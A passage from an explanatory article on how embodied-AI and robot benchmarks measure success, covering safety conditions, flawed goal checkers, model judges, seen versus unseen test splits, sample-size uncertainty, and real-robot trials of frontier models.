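*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) is a benchmark built around such cases, with 161 household scenarios and 388 safety risks in a physics simulator. The team used GPT-4o to help derive 30 safety principles from the household scenes, such as turning off a burner after use, and to help find where each one applied. They also added hazards, such as an oil bottle on the stove. People ran a reference solution for every task to make sure that an agent could complete it safely.

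Each risk has a condition and a trigger. The trigger is a risky action, and the condition must hold either before it or at some point after it. The plate must be clean before the apple goes on it, and the burner must be off at some point after the agent turns it on. About a quarter of the conditions apply before the action and three-quarters after it. Lu and colleagues report the ordinary success rate, the safe success rate (the share of tasks in which the agent reached the goal and met every triggered condition), and safety recall:

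safety recall = triggered conditions that the agent met / all triggered conditions

The study tested 16 models with three kinds of prompt. The first gave a general reminder to consider hazards, the second made the model list the risks before planning, and the third supplied the safety conditions themselves.

| Model and prompt | Success | Safe success | Recall, before the action | Recall, after the action |
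|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, general reminder | 81.3% | 33.8% | 16.7% | 81.5% |
| GPT-4o, lists risks first | 53.8% | 33.8% | 44.8% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4o, receives the conditions | 76.3% | 67.5% | 94.1% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, general reminder | 78.8% | 42.5% | 30.3% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, lists risks first | 75.0% | 52.5% | 62.9% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives the conditions | 66.2% | 58.8% | 100.0% | 89.0% |

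With the general reminder, GPT-4o broke at least one safety condition in 58% of the tasks it finished. A final-state check could catch some of these violations. For example, the goal could require the burner to be off at the end. But GPT-4o's overall recall of 61.5% implies that about two-thirds of the conditions it missed had to hold before an action, and these are the hardest to check from the final state.

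When the prompt stated the safety conditions, GPT-4o's safe success doubled, so the model could mostly act safely when it knew what to avoid but had difficulty noticing the hazard itself. When it listed the risks first, its safe success did not change and it finished a third fewer tasks. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably do better, but the difference between the two ways of checking does not depend on the model.

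The checker detects only the hazards on its list, so an agent can still cause harm that nobody anticipated. The conditions also have no deadlines, so an agent that leaves a burner on under an empty pan for twenty minutes still passes if it eventually turns the burner off.

The GPT-6 Astra study proposes rules with time limits. In its example, an open fridge must be shut within one minute, a burner with nothing on it must be off within two, and water on the floor must be gone within five. In the simulated apartment, Astra opened the fridge to put away milk and left it open from second 300 to second 765 while it carried fruit to the table. The fridge was closed by the end of the episode, so Astra's handling of it would pass a final-state check but fail the one-minute rule.

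In the same example, credit depends on how useful the result is. Toast alone scores 0.5, egg and toast 0.8, and egg, toast and coffee 1.0. Credit stays at its full value for 15 minutes, then falls linearly to zero at 30. If the usefulness score is multiplied by this time factor, egg and toast after 20 minutes score 0.8 × (30 − 20)/(30 − 15) = 0.53. Food that has burned at any point gets no credit, which fixes the flaw in the bacon goal. The team also wants the judge to keep watching for some minutes after the agent declares itself done.

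All these constants are illustrative, and someone has to choose them. A person putting away a week's shopping might reasonably leave the fridge open for four minutes, which would break the rule. The check also depends on facts that simulators still model crudely, such as when an egg starts to burn.

### What the remedies cost

Song and colleagues repair each of the checker's three steps. They measure the physical state, counting an object as released when the gripper's fingers no longer press on it. They add conditions the instruction requires and remove those it doesn't mention. Finally, they count a success only after the conditions have held for a full second, which rejects the toppling blocks.

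Stricter rules can reject good solutions, so the team checked that 1,233 expert episodes still passed. That test offers limited reassurance, because expert demonstrations had also failed to expose the original defects. They follow the route the task's author had in mind, and a repaired checker could still fail an unusual but valid one. Chen and colleagues' repair of a bottle-disposal task shows the risk. The original checker passed a robot that had knocked a bottle off the table so that it rolled into the bin area. The new one also requires the gripper to have been above the bin shortly before the bottle fell. This suits the instruction, which tells the robot to pick the bottle up and drop it in. If the instruction were only to get rid of the bottle, the rule would fail a robot that slid it over the edge into the bin.

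Auditing is cheap. Song and colleagues' system spent $0.78 on model calls and 18 minutes per task, or about $110 for all 142 tasks. A single RoboDojo episode with GPT-6 Astra costs more than ten times as much as auditing one task. Developers can also test a checker before they release it. Jiang and colleagues, whose agents build benchmarks automatically, run each new household task to see whether its checker works, its goal makes sense and its starting state loads correctly. A completed run mainly guards against false fails, so developers also have to test the checker on incomplete runs to catch false passes.

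The most flexible alternative is to have a vision-language model watch the episode and judge whether the task succeeded. It needs no predicates and can accept a solution nobody foresaw. It can also misread what it sees, as GPT-6 Astra did as the agent when its head camera seemed to show a mug hanging on a peg. The benchmark's checker correctly recorded a failure, but a model judge with the same single view might well have made the same mistake.

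*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) measured how often such judges are wrong. It showed 13 models 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources, mostly real robots, and asked whether each had succeeded. Models were scored on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures a judge recognises, so guessing scores 0.50. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. On assembly tasks that depend on fine contact, such as whether a peg is fully seated, none scored above 0.60. Judges tended to call unclear cases successes, and longer reasoning did not correct this. Models trained specifically to detect robot failures did worse than all but the smallest general-purpose models.

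A little algebra shows what such a judge does to a benchmark. Let s be the true success rate, a the share of successes that the judge recognises, and b the share of failures that it recognises. Then:

reported rate = a · s + (1 − b) · (1 − s)

Suppose a judge correctly labels 90% of successes (a = 0.90) and 64% of failures (b = 0.64), which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.77 and a bias towards success. A robot that truly succeeds 30% of the time gets a reported rate of 52%, and one that succeeds 40% of the time gets 58%, so the 10-point difference shrinks to 5.4 points. The judge's errors multiply every difference by a + b − 1, which is twice the balanced accuracy minus one. At a balanced accuracy of 0.60, a 10-point difference shrinks to 2 points.

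The panel included no frontier model from late 2026, and a newer judge would probably do better. When Navasardyan and colleagues cropped the video to the part that decided the outcome, Gemini 3 Flash's score rose 2.3 points on average and almost 11 on one simulated source. Taking a majority vote of the three best judges added only about two points and tripled the cost. A hand-written checker is still the safer choice in simulation. On RoboTwin, repairing the checkers changed at most 5.6% of any policy's verdicts, whereas the best model judge is wrong about one time in four. Real robots have no simulator state for a checker to read, so a model or a person has to judge success.

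In *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 ways to judge robot behaviour, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) compare human judges, hand-written rules, learned models and signals from inside the robot's policy, and conclude that each has drawbacks. As Song and colleagues note, the survey also finds that researchers report a judge's error rate far less often than the success rates it produces. Anyone who knew a and b could solve the equation above for s, the true success rate. But this correction works only if the judge errs equally often on every system, and checkers don't. In "click bell", the same faulty line of code removed most of X-VLA's score but left LingBot-VA's unchanged, so a benchmark would have to measure the error rates separately for each system it ranks.

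## Results in seen and unseen environments

Even with a flawless goal checker, a benchmark measures success only in the places it uses. Someone buying a kitchen robot wants to know how it will do in a kitchen that no developer has visited. Researchers estimate this by testing an agent in seen environments, which appeared in its training or practice material, and in unseen ones, which did not:

seen-unseen gap = success rate in seen environments − success rate in unseen environments

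The gap between seen and unseen scores means little without the scores themselves, because an agent that fails in both settings has no gap. "Unseen" also covers several kinds of novelty, and each makes a different shortcut fail.

| What is new | In the mug task | The shortcut that stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Room | A kitchen the agent has never entered | Going straight to where the cupboard used to be |
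| Layout | The same kitchen, with the mug and a jar swapped | Reaching for the mug's old position |
| Object | A tall glass mug in place of a white one | Picking up whatever is white |
| Wording | "Rinse my cup and put it away" | Treating the usual sentence as a label for one routine |
| Task | Fill the mug and carry it to the table | Replaying the washing routine |
| Body | A humanoid in place of a single arm | Repeating movements that suited the old arm |

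An agent can handle some changes to its environment and fail on others. In RoboFollow, for instance, π0.5's score for going to the right object fell from 99 to 46 when objects swapped places in a familiar scene.

### The first splits

ALFRED tests agents in both seen and unseen rooms. Shridhar and colleagues trained agents in 108 of the 120 simulated rooms and kept 12 back, eight of them for the final test. The seen part of that test uses training rooms with new tasks and object positions. Their best baseline's success rate fell by nine-tenths, from 4.0% in seen rooms to 0.4% in unseen ones, where people finished 91% of the tasks.

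*Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Anderson, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced Room-to-Room, which tests agents separately in buildings from the training set and in new ones. An agent follows written directions through photographs of real buildings, jumping between fixed viewpoints, and succeeds if it stops within three metres of the goal. The trained baseline succeeded on 38.6% of routes in training buildings and 21.8% in new ones, while an agent that moved at random succeeded on about 16% in both. The trained agent's advantage over the random one was therefore about three-quarters smaller in new buildings.

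Later systems did much better in unseen rooms. In 2022, Prompter, which used a language model to guess where objects were likely to be, finished about 45% of ALFRED's tasks in them. Claude 3.7's score of 82% on EB-ALFRED is not comparable, because that benchmark's "find" action removes most of what makes a room unfamiliar.

Navigation researchers have since replaced the jumps between viewpoints with small movements through continuous space. On this harder version of Room-to-Room, the best trained system reached 77.4% by October 2026. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, GPT-6 Astra reached 80% within the standard step limit and 88% with up to ten times as many steps, using notes from practice in the training buildings. The study gives no score for familiar buildings, so the size of any remaining gap between familiar and unfamiliar buildings is unknown.

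Changes to the test set can also distort a comparison. The unseen split of LHPR-VLN, a benchmark of long routes with several destinations, has 205 episodes. Cai and colleagues kept the 114 in which every target object was visible from the reference route, and Astra completed 24 of those, or 21.1%. The best published trained policy scored 2.44%, which is 5 out of 205, so it was probably tested on the full split. Even if Astra had failed all 91 discarded episodes, it would have scored 11.7% on the full split. Astra's lead is real, but smaller than the gap between the two published percentages.

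### Why "unseen" is hard to guarantee for a pretrained model

These splits worked because the researchers controlled everything the agents learned from, but nobody outside the developing company has that control over a frontier model. ALFRED's rooms come from AI2-THOR, which has been public for years, and anyone can download the benchmark's instructions and example solutions. A language model may have read the code that defines an "unseen" room before being tested in it. Developers seldom publish their training data, so outsiders can't check.

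Notes from earlier tests can leak in the same way. The makers of RPent, an agent system for robots, published what their agent had learned while exploring the robot benchmark LIBERO-PRO. Cai and colleagues sorted this material by task and gave it to Astra as notes. They disclosed this, but a model trained on the same public material could use it in a test without anyone noticing.

How much this matters depends on what the model could have memorised. A model can learn from text how to wash a mug or which tasks a benchmark contains, but not where the mug is today. Corrêa and colleagues' results are mildly reassuring, because Gemini 3.1 Pro solved nearly as many planning tasks after they replaced every familiar name with a random string. But they tested symbolic plans, and no comparable experiment covers the rooms of a household simulator.

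Researchers can work around the problem by making new scenes after the model's training ends, or by changing a familiar scene so that a memorised answer becomes wrong.

### Changing a familiar scene

LIBERO-PRO (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does the latter to LIBERO, a widely used set of table-top tasks for one robot arm. As in RoboFollow, a robot that has learned where to reach, but not what to reach for, does well until something moves. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that success rates above 90% on the original tasks could fall to zero after such changes.

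The benchmark's "Swap" suites change positions, and its "Task" suites keep the scene but change the goal. A robot that ignores its instruction fails a Task suite because it carries out the old goal. The table averages the four suites of each kind, using the results that Cai and colleagues compiled.

| System | Task suites | Swap suites |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1.3% | 20.8% |
| π_RLinf, a stronger trained policy | 51.8% | 48.3% |
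| GPT-6 Astra in RPent, low reasoning effort | 93.3% | 92.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra with notes, standard limit | 99.0% | 97.5% |

With its notes, Astra succeeded in 786 of 800 episodes within the standard limit and in 794 when allowed to continue past it. Seven of the 14 failures at the standard limit came from ten attempts at one task, in which the robot had to put a yellow and white mug in a microwave and close the door after other objects had changed places.

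π0.5's 1.3% probably exaggerates how much it had memorised. If the published Task results come from before Chen, Zhou and colleagues repaired LIBERO-PRO's contradictory instructions, some of π0.5's failures were cases of doing exactly what the instruction asked. The Swap result, 20.8%, is better evidence of memorised positions, and it agrees with what Guo and colleagues found in RoboFollow.

Astra's near-perfect score also needs some qualification. On most benchmarks in the study, Astra first studied successful demonstrations of the test tasks. For LIBERO-PRO, it had notes from earlier exploration that covered strategy, common mistakes and recovery for each base task. The notes contained no coordinates or recorded movements from the test episodes, so Astra couldn't have replayed a stored solution. But they came from the same families of changed tasks, so the tasks were not entirely new to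 it.

Si, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Fewer Tokens, Better Action*, tested Astra on 200 LIBERO-PRO episodes without any memory from earlier ones. It succeeded in 83% when it called robot functions one at a time and 94% when it wrote short programs that combined them. Astra still had a general guide to operating the robot, and it could call π0.5 to make difficult grasps and read whether the checker had recorded a success. Even so, the result suggests that notes from earlier episodes were not the main reason Astra handled the changes so well.

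### When the original scene is no easier

A policy trained on LIBERO's demonstrations has seen the original layouts but not the changed ones. Astra, a general-purpose model, has had no such practice, so both may be equally new to it. Espinola, Zhang and Xiang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Action*, ran six frontier models on the original version of LIBERO-10, a set of ten long tasks. The models had no demonstrations, task-specific hints or ready-made skills. They received two small camera images and the arm's measured position, then gave a target for the gripper, at most 80 times per episode.

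GPT-6 Astra did best in Espinola and colleagues' study, at 44%. In the LIBERO-PRO study, it scored 97% and 90% on changed versions of the same ten tasks. The changes can't have made the tasks easier, so the difference must come from the test conditions. Espinola and colleagues stopped an episode after 900 control steps (45 seconds of motion), while the LIBERO-PRO run allowed 10,000 (more than eight minutes). The LIBERO-PRO run also let Astra inspect larger images and convert a point in an image into a position in the room. In Espinola and colleagues' study, the model kept its written history but only the last two sets of images.

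For a general-purpose model, then, the amount of help can matter more than whether the layout is new. A fair comparison of seen and unseen environments would change only the scene and keep the tools, notes and step limit fixed. Neither study does this. Cai and colleagues' tests on DexJoCo, a set of tasks for robot hands, don't isolate the effect of a new scene either. They varied the lighting, table height, table texture and camera position. Astra succeeded in 78% of 55 episodes and π0.5's published score is 40%, but there are no runs without the variations, so it isn't clear how much the variations lowered either score.

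### How many episodes a gap needs

A gap is the difference between two estimates, and each has its own error. If p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, from n₁ and n₂ independent episodes, the approximate 95% margin is:

margin = 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

If an agent washes and stores a mug in 80% of episodes in a kitchen it has practised in and 50% in a new one, the measured gap is 30 percentage points. The reliability of that measurement depends on the number of episodes.

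| Episodes in each kitchen | Margin | Range for the true gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±40 points | −10 to 70 |
| 100 | ±13 points | 17 to 43 |
| 1,000 | ±4 points | 26 to 34 |

With ten episodes in each kitchen, the agent might even be better in the new one. The formula is only rough for such small samples, but no formula would make the estimate precise. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many episodes, which is expensive when one episode can cost tens of dollars.

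Differences between models are also uncertain. In Espinola and colleagues' test, Gemini 4 Argon scored 43%, one point behind Astra. With 100 episodes per configuration, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 points, so we can't tell from this test which model is better. Espinola and colleagues also ran every model at three levels of reasoning effort and reported each model's best result, which tends to favour configurations that got lucky.

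Episodes in the same room aren't independent evidence about rooms in general, either. ALFRED's unseen test has more than 1,500 instructions but only eight rooms. If one room has an awkward sink, every task that uses the sink becomes harder, and running more tasks there won't show how common awkward sinks are. A benchmark meant to predict success in new homes needs many homes, even if that means running only a few episodes in each.

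### Practice, then new scenes

AA-Robotics-Sim, which Artificial Analysis released in November 2026, comes closer to how someone might use a robot. A language model controls a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid, which has 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a head camera. For each of ten tasks, the model gets five practice episodes, each in a different scene. It keeps only the files it wrote during practice, such as notes and code. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes, starting each time from a fresh copy of those files, so it can't learn from one test scene to the next.

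Each test scene has a different room, lighting, layout and set of objects, and the task details change too. For example, the model has to play a new melody on a toy piano, or solve a new chess problem and move the piece. It can't rely on memorised movements, but it can still use notes about how the hands respond.

| Model | Full successes, of 100 | Score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 61 | 71.0 |
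| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43 | 57.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 41 | 53.7 |

Astra leads Fable by 18 points, with a margin of 14 by the formula above, so the lead is probably real. The two-point difference between Fable and Sol could easily be chance.

Success rates differed sharply between tasks. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode without disturbing a package. Astra also succeeded in every episode of the piano, abacus and conveyor tasks, so these four tasks accounted for 40 of its 61 successes. No model got a single item of laundry into the washing machine, and across 90 attempts at loading the dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack. Artificial Analysis's overall figure of 61% is therefore a poor guide to how the robot would do on any particular chore, which it would probably complete either almost every time or hardly ever.

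Familiarity can't explain why the models did better at walking and pressing keys than at laundry, because all the test scenes were new. Walking and pressing keys involve firm surfaces and simple contact, whereas laundry changes shape whenever the robot touches it. AA-Robotics-Sim has no seen condition, so it can't separate the difficulty of a chore from the difficulty of a new room. Running the same models again in their practice scenes would show whether novelty contributes to the laundry failures, though it almost certainly doesn't.

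Novelty is more likely to have a real effect when fixtures are unfamiliar. Cai and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra no demonstrations or practice in the simulated apartment where it had knocked things off a desk. One tap had a handle that needed turning, but Astra kept pushing it while the sink filled and overflowed. Astra also failed to take bacon out of the fridge because the open door blocked the robot's free arm from the shelf, and the door swung shut when the robot let go of it to reach in. The benchmarks' demonstrations would have shown Astra how a tap turns and where to stand. These failures are too few and selective to estimate a failure rate from, but they show problems that demonstrations may have been hiding.

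### New tasks and new bodies

The eight RoboDojo tasks without demonstrations give some evidence about unfamiliar tasks. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on them without notes, and it succeeded in 31% of 400 episodes. Cai and colleagues later gave it notes based on demonstrations of RoboDojo's other tasks, and it succeeded in 15% of 40 episodes. The 16-point difference has a margin of error of 12 points, so the notes may have made Astra perform worse, perhaps by suggesting methods that suited other tasks. But Astra also had information that it would get more time if it ran out of steps, and the set-ups differed in other ways. On the benchmark's precision tasks, where Astra had notes from demonstrations of the tasks themselves, its success rate rose from 4% to 15%.

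Learning to plan seems to transfer better than copying demonstrated methods. Si and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, to write short programs that call robot functions, using only 45 LIBERO-PRO episodes and rewarding it for finishing the task. On 655 episodes from tasks and benchmarks outside its training, its success rate rose from 18.8% to 44.1%. On RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for two-armed robots, it rose from 14.0% to 52.4%. The model learned to decide which functions to call, check the results and try again. It didn't have to learn the movements, because the functions included policies that others had trained for each benchmark.

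Testing a model in a new body is harder, because changing the body also changes the task. *Robots' Last Exam*, a benchmark released on 28 November 2026, comes close to a controlled comparison, according to a Chinese news report, 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026). The benchmark has 16 complete jobs in simulated workplaces, such as making a latte or ringing up purchases. In one version the model controls two free-floating grippers and a camera, and in the other it controls a wheeled two-armed robot whose joints limit what it can reach.

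With floating grippers, Claude Fable 5.2 finished five of the 16 jobs, Claude Opus 5.5 finished two and GPT-6.2 Astra finished one. With the robot's body, none of the nine models finished any. Each model had one attempt per job, so a model with a true success rate of 20% could still score zero. But if the body made no difference for Fable, all five of its successes would come with floating grippers only about 2% of the time, which is decent evidence that the arms and joints are themselves an obstacle.

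Many of the jobs are also long. Opus 5.5 completed 49% of 80 separate subtasks, each starting from a correct intermediate state, but only two of the full jobs. Compounding errors, as well as the unfamiliar workplace, therefore help explain why Astra succeeded only once.

Models' ability to use unfamiliar robot bodies is improving quickly. In July 2026, Anthropic concluded from its own tests that frontier models could not operate a humanoid without a policy already trained to control it. On a good run, though, a model could walk a four-legged robot slowly through a maze. Four months later, every model in AA-Robotics-Sim walked a humanoid to its goal every time. The two tests differ in their interfaces, so the change isn't all due to better models.

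### Real robots

An agent that has done well in simulation faces its least familiar environment on a physical robot. Friction, lighting and camera angles differ from the simulator's, a dropped part stays on the floor, and events continue while the model computes its next action. Cai and colleagues tested how much of GPT-6 Astra's ability would carry over by running it on eight real robots, ranging from single arms to a humanoid.

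In these trials, Astra did not have the two kinds of help behind its best simulated scores. It received no demonstrations, only written information about each robot, such as its joint limits and camera positions, and sometimes advice on the task. Each trial had a time limit, usually 60 minutes, instead of a step limit. A person held an emergency stop and judged whether the task had succeeded. The table adds exact 95% confidence intervals for the success rate, assuming the trials are independent.

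| Task | Successes | Range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 | 73–100% |
| Folding cloth, on one arm | 2 of 4 | 7–93% |
| Driving around to find something | 9 of 23 | 20–61% |
| Inserting a plug | 0 of 11 | 0–28% |

The ranges are wide, but those for rigid objects and plugs don't overlap. Astra can grasp and place the mug in the real world, at least when it is in plain view. The cloth result alone shows almost nothing.

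Astra's results differed most between simulation and real robots when it had to insert a plug. In RoboDojo, it plugged in a charger in all five attempts when it had demonstrations and up to ten times the normal steps. On three real robots, without either, it never inserted a plug. Because the demonstrations and step limits also differed, the gap can't be attributed to the real world alone. In simulation, a gripper that misses can try again without consequence, whereas two of the three attempts on one of the real arms ended when its joints reported a collision fault, a kind of fault Astra could not recover from.

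Astra's success also depended on what its cameras showed. When it tried to put a flower in a vase with a single arm, the arm held the stem from above, so the opening was out of the wrist camera's view, and the flower fell beside the vase. On a two-armed robot, Astra moved the free arm to point its camera at the opening, and the flower went in. People who record demonstrations seldom do this because they watch the scene with their own eyes, so a policy trained on their recordings has little chance to learn it.

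Other failures came from overheated hardware. One robot's finger reached 62 °C during repeated grasps and forced a stop, and another robot's torso overheated and ended both attempts at collecting flowers. On the robot with human-like hands, Astra grasped nothing in three attempts by itself but succeeded in three of three with grasping routines that a person had written. The assisted results are closer to a test of Astra plus a good engineer than of Astra alone.

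Trained robot policies also struggle in unfamiliar real settings. *introducing phail* tested such policies on a real arm that moves objects into a container. Performance dropped sharply when the only change between runs was which side of the workspace the container or the outside camera stood on. This is the physical counterpart of LIBERO-PRO's swapped objects. The policies did best on the objects with the most demonstrations, but even there they completed only half of the task.

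Other tests suggest that simulation can predict real performance fairly well if the two match closely. For *Robots' Last Exam*, GPT-6 Astra wrote control programs for pouring water, wiping a whiteboard and lifting a rubbish bag. Researchers tuned the programs in simulation, froze them, and ran them on a real robot with the same dimensions and camera settings as the simulated one. The programs succeeded 85.6% of the time on the real robot, and the success rate for each task was 8 to 13 percentage points lower than in simulation, 新浪科技 reported. This is probably close to a best case, because the three tasks were fairly short and the simulator was carefully matched to the robot.

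Simulated benchmarks predict how policies will rank on real robots better than they predict success rates. RoboLab is a simulated benchmark with 120 tasks and no training set. NVIDIA, whose researchers built it, found that it ranks trained policies much as a real-robot comparison called RoboArena does. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.1% on RoboLab, against 42.9% for the best trained policy, so it would probably also lead on tasks like RoboArena's, though its success rate there could differ.

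Progress on real robots has been fast since the summer. The robotics company XDOF runs Ember-0, which tests a real two-armed robot on 16 tasks with 30 attempts at each. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), reports that average success rose from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. If both models had all 480 attempts, the 21.6-point gain has a margin of error of about 6 points, so it is unlikely to be chance.

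Success at some tasks rose sharply, from 10% to 90% for picking up bread with tongs. GPT-6.2 Astra also tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no earlier model had done in 143 valid attempts. The robot had no sense of touch, and the model still needed about 10 seconds to decide on each set of movements, down from 15. The model failed most of its attempts overall, but XDOF expects the test to become too easy for models soon.

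Playground, a company that ranks robot policies, found the same acceleration across five benchmarks it tracked from January 2025 (*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating*, 2026). The share of tasks that the best policy finished at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% in the next three months. Most real-robot tasks are still below that 80% threshold. Playground calculates that if progress continues at its pace since September, one system will be able to complete about 90% of the most difficult tasks on a major real-robot benchmark within a year. That projection extrapolates from only three months, which included the release of two unusually strong models.
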